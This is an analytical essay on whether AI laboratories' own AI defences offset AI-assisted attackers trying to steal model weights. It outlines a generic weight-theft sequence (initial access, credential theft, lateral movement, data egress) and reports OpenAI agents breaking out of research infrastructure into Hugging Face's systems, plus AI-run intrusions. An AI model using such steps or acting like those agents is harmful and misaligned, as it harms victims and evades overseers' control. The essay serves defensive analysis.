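# Can AI laboratories' own AI defences offset AI-assisted attackers?

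## What are AI laboratories defending, against whom, and how do they use AI to do it?

AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Criminals and foreign governments have reason to steal what they hold, above all the trained models. The laboratories have begun using these models to review their source code, sort security alerts, search their systems for weak points and detect people who misuse their access. Attackers use AI too, to find software flaws, write programs that exploit them and run intrusions. They can pay for a commercial model, run a stolen one, or download an open-weight model, which its developer has published so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. A laboratory has its strongest model before outsiders do, and it can read its own code and logs, which outsiders normally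 cannot. It is an open question whether this privileged access offsets what attackers gain from AI.

### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers within a fixed structure, the architecture, until the model does well on large amounts of text and other data. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and passes each input through them. This does not require the laboratory, so anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model.

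Using a stolen frontier model costs far less than building one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Anyone who wants to reproduce a model needs the computing power, data and engineering methods that went into it, and RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

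The saving would tempt a rival developer, but a criminal group or an intelligence service may care more about privacy. A laboratory can monitor customers who use a model through its servers and close their accounts. It can do neither to a thief with a private copy, who can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The laboratory also cannot recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

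Besides model weights, AI laboratories have to protect the know-how behind their models, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. This know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can sometimes give it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are large and few people need to read the whole file. RAND's 2024 report assumes terabytes of data per frontier model, enough to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. But paying customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the laboratory cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

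### How a theft would proceed

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of attacking model weights, in nine categories that range from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. A real operation would combine several of them. Suppose a group wants the weights of a model in commercial use.

The group first needs a way in. A laboratory's attack surface is every point where an outsider could get in or exert influence, including staff, suppliers and hardware as well as software. The group might trick an employee into opening a file, or tamper with a software component that the laboratory installs from outside. It might also use a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

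The group can now run commands on one machine, probably an ordinary laptop with no access to anything important. So it looks for passwords, access keys, and the small files that prove a user has already logged in. With these credentials, it can pass for an employee. The attack then closely resembles one by an insider, a person who misuses legitimate access, and the laboratory's systems may detect nothing wrong with any single login.

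The group then moves between machines, which security engineers call lateral movement. It uses each account to reach another computer, collects more credentials there, and tries to gain wider permissions (privilege escalation). Its target is the weights, which are usually on servers in a data centre, though some are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. RAND lists such extra, less protected copies as a separate attack vector.

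Once the group controls an account or program that can read the full files, it still has to get them out of the protected network. Data leaving a network is called egress, and terabytes of it are hard to hide. The group can send the data slowly, disguise it as normal traffic, or carry it out on a physical device.

A defender can stop this attack at any step. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers of its own models, lists ten security controls. A security blogger summarises them in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts make stolen credentials less useful. Network segmentation, which divides the network into compartments, makes it harder for an intruder to move through it. Two people must approve access to model weights, and a cap on outgoing bandwidth slows the last step. Only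 one of the ten controls, central monitoring with anomaly detection (software that flags departures from normal behaviour), is an obvious place for machine learning. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A security control that stops an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacking operations by resources and skill into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each category has all the abilities of those below it. RAND matched each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection needed to secure a system against that category.

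| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly states |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here because RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors infeasible for anyone in the first three categories but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A laboratory that prepares only for criminals can therefore leave those eight open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the highest level into concrete requirements, describes opponents with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

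These ratings are expert opinion, based on RAND's interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND took a rough centre of their views on what each kind of attacker could do. The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. They scored what was feasible at the time, and RAND warned that this could change substantially. AI could change it by letting a small criminal group do work that used to need a large team of specialists, which would raise the group's rating.

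### Where the laboratories stand

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Reuters account in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staff member who has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Gupta takes the ratings to mean that current protections can deter cybercriminals. If Rosen is right, that overstates the protection, because SL3 is the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

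Anthropic's own account supports this, at least for state attackers. The company protects its model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it first applied to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's scale, not RAND's, despite the shared number. According to the blogger's summary of the August report, Anthropic designed these protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, and it believes that no other frontier developer can resist such attackers either. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this is better evidence than the anonymous rating.

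Anthropic also expects the job to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which enlarges the attack surface, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive each time a laboratory closes an easier route to its model's abilities, such as distillation, in which a rival copies some of those abilities by training its own model on the laboratory model's outputs.

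Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would take systems cut off from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* also quotes her as saying that such measures slow the work of refining models and make a company less competitive. This explains some of the appeal of AI defence, since a laboratory that could get the same protection from software would not have to slow its researchers down.

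### What attackers already do with AI

Attackers are already using AI. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes the model finding valuable databases, collecting credentials, installing back doors and extracting data, which covers most of the stages above. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state, and China's embassy rejected the claim. The 2026 Risk Report describes a different sort of case, in which intruders used customers' compromised accounts or access keys to turn Claude on those same customers. Anthropic caught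 several of these intruders only by comparing many requests over time. In September Anthropic (2026) published a further review of misuse, including cyber operations, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of it involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class. That is mildly encouraging for the defenders, but a laboratory can report only the misuse it notices on its own service, and it cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines.

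### How the laboratories use AI in their own defence

*The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the fullest public description of a laboratory's defences by its own leadership. He wrote it after a large group of OpenAI's own AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke out of the company's research infrastructure in July and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with credentials leaked online. Brockman sees the episode as a preview of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do, and concedes that OpenAI had underestimated its models. He describes the company's defence in four parts.

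The first is AI code auditing, in which a model reads source code, looks for security flaws and proposes repairs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, checks changes to the company's software and helps developers correct mistakes before the code goes into use. Brockman wants real flaws caught before release and a shorter wait between discovery and repair. He says a longer list of suspected flaws for humans to check would be a failure.

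Models also triage security alerts, deciding which are real and urgent. Large companies generate far more alerts than their staff can read carefully. Brockman reports that AI now looks at almost all of OpenAI's alerts before any human does. The company is connecting some of these detections to automatic responses within fixed limits, while people still make the most consequential decisions.

Third, OpenAI uses its models to search its own systems continuously for routes that an intruder could take, such as a wrongly configured server or an account with more permissions than its owner needs. This use most closely matches the theft described earlier because it looks at how small weaknesses can be combined. Brockman gives an example from his personal website. He asked a publicly available model to assess the site, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. He said many were probably harmless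 alone, but an attacker might have combined them with others. The model then spent an hour fixing the problems.

The last part is ordinary security engineering: isolated networks, prompt software updates to fix vulnerabilities, and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. OpenAI wants systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. AI can help check and maintain these controls, but the controls themselves provide the protection. Brockman lists them separately, which suggests that he does not expect capable models to make them redundant.

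The essay is an interested party's account of its own methods, and part of it recommends OpenAI's products. It does not report the rate of missed attacks or the number of intrusions stopped. Brockman argues that AI may eventually favour defenders, but he also says open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier in cyber abilities.

Anthropic also plans to use AI to monitor insiders, a use that Brockman does not list. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) already described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as widely used inside the company, including for security work. The August report sets a more ambitious goal, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic wants to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or machine. It calls this an "eyes on everything"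 state, and Mowshowitz judges the company to be some way from it.

### What "offset" means

Nobody disputes that these tools find real problems, but they must do more than that to offset the attackers' gain. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt by a given category of attacker gets the weights out of the laboratory, and let *N* be the number of such attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For that category, AI defence offsets AI-assisted attack if this yearly chance is no higher with both sides using AI than it would be if neither did.

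The risk of a successful attack depends on how many attempts attackers make and how likely each is to succeed, and AI can increase both. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI lets them make a hundred attempts with no gain in skill, that chance rises to about 63 per cent. Defenders would then have to cut the success rate of each attempt to roughly a tenth to return to the original risk, and cut it further if the attackers had also become more skilful.

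A laboratory can offset attackers' gains from AI without being secure. If a determined state could steal its model weights before AI and can do so just as easily now, the laboratory has offset those gains but is still vulnerable. The answer may also depend on the attacker. AI defence might more than offset what criminals have gained but do little against a state that can recruit an employee or tamper with hardware. Any new weaknesses that the defensive AI introduces must also be counted against its benefits.

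## How long is the defender's head start?

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* attributes the defenders' head start to early access to frontier models and direct access to their own code. Early access means that a laboratory uses a model before release, runs it without the safeguards imposed on customers, and can use far more computing power on a search than most intruders can. Attackers can copy only some of these advantages, so the length of the head start depends on which matters most.

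### What attackers can copy

A lab's use of its own models before release is the part of its head start that attackers would find hardest to copy. Anthropic, for instance, had an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview before it gave a much stronger one to selected partners on 7 April 2026, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. An outsider could get an unreleased model only by stealing its weights or taking over the account of someone allowed to use it.

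Freedom from safeguards is the easiest of the defender's advantages for attackers to copy. When a customer's activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output or pass the request to a less capable model, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI can remove these restraints for its own use. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company had switched off an unreleased model's guardrails for the July test that ended in Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards by "abliteration", a modification that stops a model refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, claims in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight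 model has an abliterated version, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term.

An attacker with money can close part of the defender's lead by buying computing power, which may account for more of that lead than it seems to. With a larger budget, a model can read more code and try more approaches before it gives up. Lyptus Research rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study. When the researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. In the same study, this length doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. That probably overstates the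 budget's effect, because some of the failed tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt even without the larger budget.

Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits for running models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits, the programs that use a known flaw to break into a system.

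A laboratory's access to its own source code and internal documents remains an advantage even when attackers get a better model. A model with the code can trace how data moves through a program, whereas an attacker without it has to send inputs from outside and infer the rest. An attacker can get the same access only by first breaking in or getting help from an employee. But the advantage covers only part of what a laboratory runs, because laboratories also depend on open-source software, which anyone can read, and on commercial products whose code they cannot read.

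### The lag in months

Most public estimates of the head start compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers take the best open-weight model, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between them.

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag closed ones in general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

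A model's general ability is only a rough guide to its hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

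AISI also tested models in simulated company networks. In one of these, a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

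AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. But it is more relevant to a laboratory, because stealing weights is also a long operation with many steps. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither model's score measures how well it would do against a laboratory's security team. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a gap. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

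Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, give a newer figure, using a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores 160 on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare that score with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. By October the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

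AISI and Epoch measure the gap differently, so their figures don't show that it has widened since July. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open model's release, while Epoch counts back from October. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and counting back from then gives a lag of four to six months, about the same as AISI's. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model is released and grows until the next one.

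Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. A laboratory would be wise to plan for about four months, since it loses more by overestimating its lead than by underestimating it.

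### What shortens the lead, and what lengthens it

These lags matter less to an attacker who can misuse a closed model. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 did not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Someone who can trick a commercial model into helping can use it from the day of release, with only safeguards and monitoring to stop them. Stolen accounts also let attackers use closed models. The intruders in Anthropic's August risk report who used customers' compromised accounts got those customers' access, with the usual restrictions. An account with permission for advanced security work would be far more useful to them.

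Each strong open-weight release shortens the lead for everyone at once, and no one can withdraw the release. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, followed GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading American models at attacking systems but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped develop exploits without refusing.

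Open-weight models are also cheap to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one long run in a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek made less progress in each run.

The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference in ability when it had models attack two simulated corporate networks. WIRED reported the test, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises it. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. The gap was larger in the harder network, where the attacker had to move from one company into another. There the OpenAI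 model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Two scenarios are too few to overturn the lag estimates, but they suggest that a lead of several months can make a modest difference to results.

Attackers can also work out a flaw by studying its fix, which open-source developers often publish before users receive it in an update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker working this way doesn't need a model that can discover the flaw, because the defender has already found it.

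Developers can lengthen the lead by holding models back. The published lags start when a closed model comes out, so any weeks of internal use before that add to the lead. Mantell and Stewart note that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. OpenAI keeps some models from the general public for longer through its Daybreak programme, in which security teams apply for access to advanced cyber models for authorised defensive work. In November it offered its new GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in one tier of the programme. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was still five points ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index in mid-October, more than six months after partners received it.

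Some developers of open-weight models have also started to hold back. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company described the model's offensive cyber ability as "by design, below what our pipeline can produce", and behind that of frontier closed models. It plans to raise that level gradually. This restraint is voluntary, and another developer can undo it by publishing a stronger model. Anyone with the weights can also train them further, which may recover some of the missing ability.

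### Giving defenders access first

Attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, so a developer cannot easily build a model that helps only defenders. But it can choose who gets the model first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a 2025 paper on this approach, known as differential access. If defenders get a capability some months before everyone else, they can find and fix flaws while few attackers can exploit them.

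OpenAI announced a version of this in December 2025, with tiers of access for customers who work on cyber defence. Its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. The company said it was still working out which abilities to offer widely and which to restrict.

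Most defenders, however, are not on the list. Willison argues that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. He cites the Hugging Face episode, in which the company's investigators had to turn to an open-weight model after the safeguards on closed ones blocked their work. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in a July letter quoted by CBS News that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

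That argument assumes that defenders gain as much as attackers from the same tool. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is persuasive where defenders are slow to install fixes, but less so for a well-staffed software company, which may be able to move as fast as its attackers once it has the model.

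Experience since GLM-5.3's release has not settled the question. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos in cyber ability and that, over a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his view, but is more nervous about it and expects an expensive period of adjustment. The lack of public signs of harm in the first month is weak evidence because competent intruders try to avoid being noticed.

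A laboratory always has access to its own model, so restricting access to models affects it mainly through its suppliers. If a supplier cannot get a model strong enough to find the flaws in a tool the laboratory relies on, those flaws remain unfixed and may give attackers a way into the laboratory.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead in months helps only if defenders repair flaws within it. Suppose that a laboratory's new model reveals a backlog of *B*₀ flaws on its first day, and that the number still open halves every *h* months. After *t* months the number left is

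*B*(*t*) = *B*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Suppose also that attackers get an equally good model after four months. By then, about 16 per cent of the backlog is left if it halves every 1.5 months, and about 40 per cent if it halves every 3 months. With a seven-month lead, the top of AISI's range, those shares fall to about 4 and 20 per cent. The share left depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so repairing flaws twice as fast reduces it as much as doubling the lead. A laboratory has more control over its own repairs than over when its rivals publish their weights.

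The example's most serious fault is that it leaves out the new flaws developers introduce as they keep writing code. If *r* new flaws appear each month and the laboratory repairs them at the same rate as the old ones, the backlog levels off at about 1.44 × *r* × *h* instead of shrinking towards zero. With a starting backlog of 1,000 flaws and 100 new ones a month, the faster team has about 340 open flaws after four months instead of 160, and the slower team has about 660 instead of 400.

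A better model can also find flaws in old code that earlier models missed. Each new frontier model therefore brings a new backlog, and the laboratory has to start fixing flaws again with another few months' lead. The October disclosures that unsettled Lambert suggest how quickly known flaws can accumulate across the software industry.

The steady halving is also a simplification, because teams tend to make the easy repairs first, and the rest may need a redesign or a supplier's help. A repair also protects nobody until it reaches the machines in use. When OpenAI checked its own repairs, it found a gap between those engineers had merged into the code and those running across its systems.

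Not all attackers wait until the end of the fourth month, because weaker models can find some of the flaws earlier. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, attackers with an equal model still lack the laboratory's private code, so they may never find some of the remaining flaws. The percentages also count all flaws equally, although most are of no use to an attacker and a few could give access to the weights.

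## Must the defender find every flaw while the attacker needs only one?

A laboratory can repair most of its flaws before attackers can find them and still leave one that they can use. Security engineers often say that the attacker has to find one flaw while the defender has to find them all. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives this asymmetry as a reason to expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. How much the asymmetry harms a laboratory depends on whether attackers' models find the same flaws as the laboratory's models, and on what an intruder still has to do after using the first flaw.

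### A system with 200 flaws

Suppose that a system has 200 exploitable flaws and the defender's model finds 95 per cent of them. The defender fixes these 190, and 10 remain. The attacker has a weaker model, which finds any given flaw with probability 0.1. If that also holds for the remaining ten, and each find is independent of the others, the attacker finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

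Without the repairs, the attacker would have been almost certain to find something. The defender has therefore removed 95 per cent of the flaws but only about a third of the risk. Finding 99 per cent would leave two flaws and a risk of 19 per cent.

Now suppose instead that the weaker model finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds. It still finds about 20 of the original 200, but the defender has already fixed them all, so the attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw is close to zero. The risk has fallen even though both models are as capable as before. It depends on *u*, the chance that the attacker's model finds a flaw given that the defender's model missed it. At *u* = 0.1 the risk is 65 per cent, and at *u* = 0.01 it is about 10 per cent.

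*u* is probably lower than the attacker's overall find rate, because flaws that survive a strong model's search tend to be hard to find. But two models can miss different kinds of flaws, so the weaker one may find some that the stronger one missed.

### Do different searchers find the same flaws?

Security researchers disagreed long before AI about how often people independently find the same flaw. In an online discussion of *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) called the question open, while his critic said that long experience had taught him to expect a correlation between what different people find.

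The first large measurements came in 2017 and are now dated because they describe human searchers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-days that their finders had kept secret. According to CyberScoop, it put the chance that someone else would independently find and disclose such a flaw at 5.7 per cent a year. Exploits for these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months (The Intercept, 2017). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates of 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android. Neither study could count a second finder who kept quiet, so the true rates were probably higher. Even so, a flaw that defenders fixed was seldom one that a particular attacker was about to use.

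Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how often different AI models find the same flaws, and at first sight their results conflict. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had the compiled programs but no source code and no hint of where to look. They found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later, and 54 of these, or 77 per cent, appeared in only one model's reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software tools on the source code of a gateway that passes requests to AI models. Of the 265 confirmed flaws, 38, or 14 per cent, were found by only one model.

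Much of the difference comes from how the studies were set up. With more searchers, fewer flaws are found by only one of them. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their 24 combinations twice on about 150 files, while Kim and colleagues ran each of seven models once per component, on software with some 90,000 functions. The share of flaws that the best single searcher missed matters more to a defender, and on this the studies roughly agree. The best combination in the gateway study found 160 of the 265 flaws, so it missed 40 per cent. In the Windows study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 46 of the surviving flaws, so it missed at least 24 of the 70, or 34 per cent.

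These results show that a weaker model can find flaws that a stronger one has missed. In the gateway study, the open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, although the three ran with different tools. In the Windows study, GLM-5.3 found few flaws overall, but one was in a function that all six other models had examined much earlier in their searches.

Different models also tend to find and miss the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that an AI system from AISLE, the researchers' employer, had already found. Each model received the files containing the flaw and made four passes. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11. Given how often each model succeeded, one would expect fewer than one flaw in either group if their results were independent. Difficulty varied with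 the programming language. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, a language common in operating systems and network software.

Because every flaw in tests of this kind comes from the strong system's list, they can show how many of those flaws a weaker model also finds, but not how many it would find that the strong system missed, which is what *u* measures. The same limit applies to *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), in which David and Gervais gave models the files containing six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. Three of GPT-5.5's successes were on one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models in an earlier AISLE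 test caught that flaw once they had the relevant code. It was evidently among the easier ones, so finding it is weak evidence of how well cheap models would do on the rest.

The Windows study is more encouraging about serious flaws, where the models' findings overlapped most with Microsoft's repairs. Of the 64 findings that could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges, Microsoft's updates over the next nine months repaired the flaw in 48 cases and blocked the exploit another way in six. The updates stopped 20 of the 70 findings that could only crash the machine. However, the repairs took up to nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the head start.

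Some of the apparent difference between models is luck. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran the same model twice, both runs found between 35 and 83 per cent of the flaws that either found, depending on the model. Simecek and colleagues estimate that one pass finds 68 per cent of what four passes find. A defender can recover many missed flaws by searching again, and still more by changing models. In their test, one pass from each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four passes of the best one.

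A laboratory can search its own code with every open-weight model that its attackers can download. Once it has done so repeatedly, and with its own models too, an attacker using the same models needs luck, better tools or private training to find something new. The extra searches take computing time and produce more reports to check, but a laboratory can handle this more easily than most organisations. It benefits only if it does use its rivals' models, and Brockman's account of OpenAI's defences describes searches with the company's own.

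### Do flaws run out?

Finding more flaws protects a system only if it noticeably reduces the number left to find. Rescorla questioned whether it does. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. In that case, so many flaws would remain that a year of repairs would hardly change an attacker's chances.

Ozment reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Using the records of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, he found that people were discovering flaws in it at a falling rate. A later analysis with more data confirmed the decline but found that it started later and was slower than he had first predicted. In these studies, too, people had searched the software by hand.

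The answer seems to depend on which AI model is searching. Kim and colleagues gave each model a fixed amount of output per Windows component and counted the new flaws found in each third of that output. Grok 4.7 found 18, then 6, then 1, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the code was nearly clean. GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 in the same components, with no sign of running out. When a model stops finding new flaws, it may only have reached the limit of its own ability.

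The Windows study's results can also be checked against a partial list of the flaws in these components, the 228 that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The seven models together found 58 of them. A defender who had fixed every flaw the models reported would still have been exposed to the other 170.

Small programs that many people have already searched may have fewer flaws left to find. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that the developers of Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. A laboratory's own software is probably more like Firefox, because it is large and its developers constantly add to it.

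Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied effects outside the laboratory by tracking the companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese firms, which could not use the model. Flaws credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month at the average company. Reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, also roughly tripled. If Mythos Preview had been exhausting the supply of flaws, outsiders would probably have found fewer in the same code. The increase is therefore evidence against a shrinking supply, although some of the outside reports may predate the companies' own searches, and public models were improving too.

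Mosk also finds that the share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese firms. He interprets this as a sign that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so much of the fall in the share must come from the larger total of published flaws. The one-flaw argument depends on the number, which may take more than a few months to fall because attackers can go on using flaws they collected earlier.

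### An intruder needs more than one flaw

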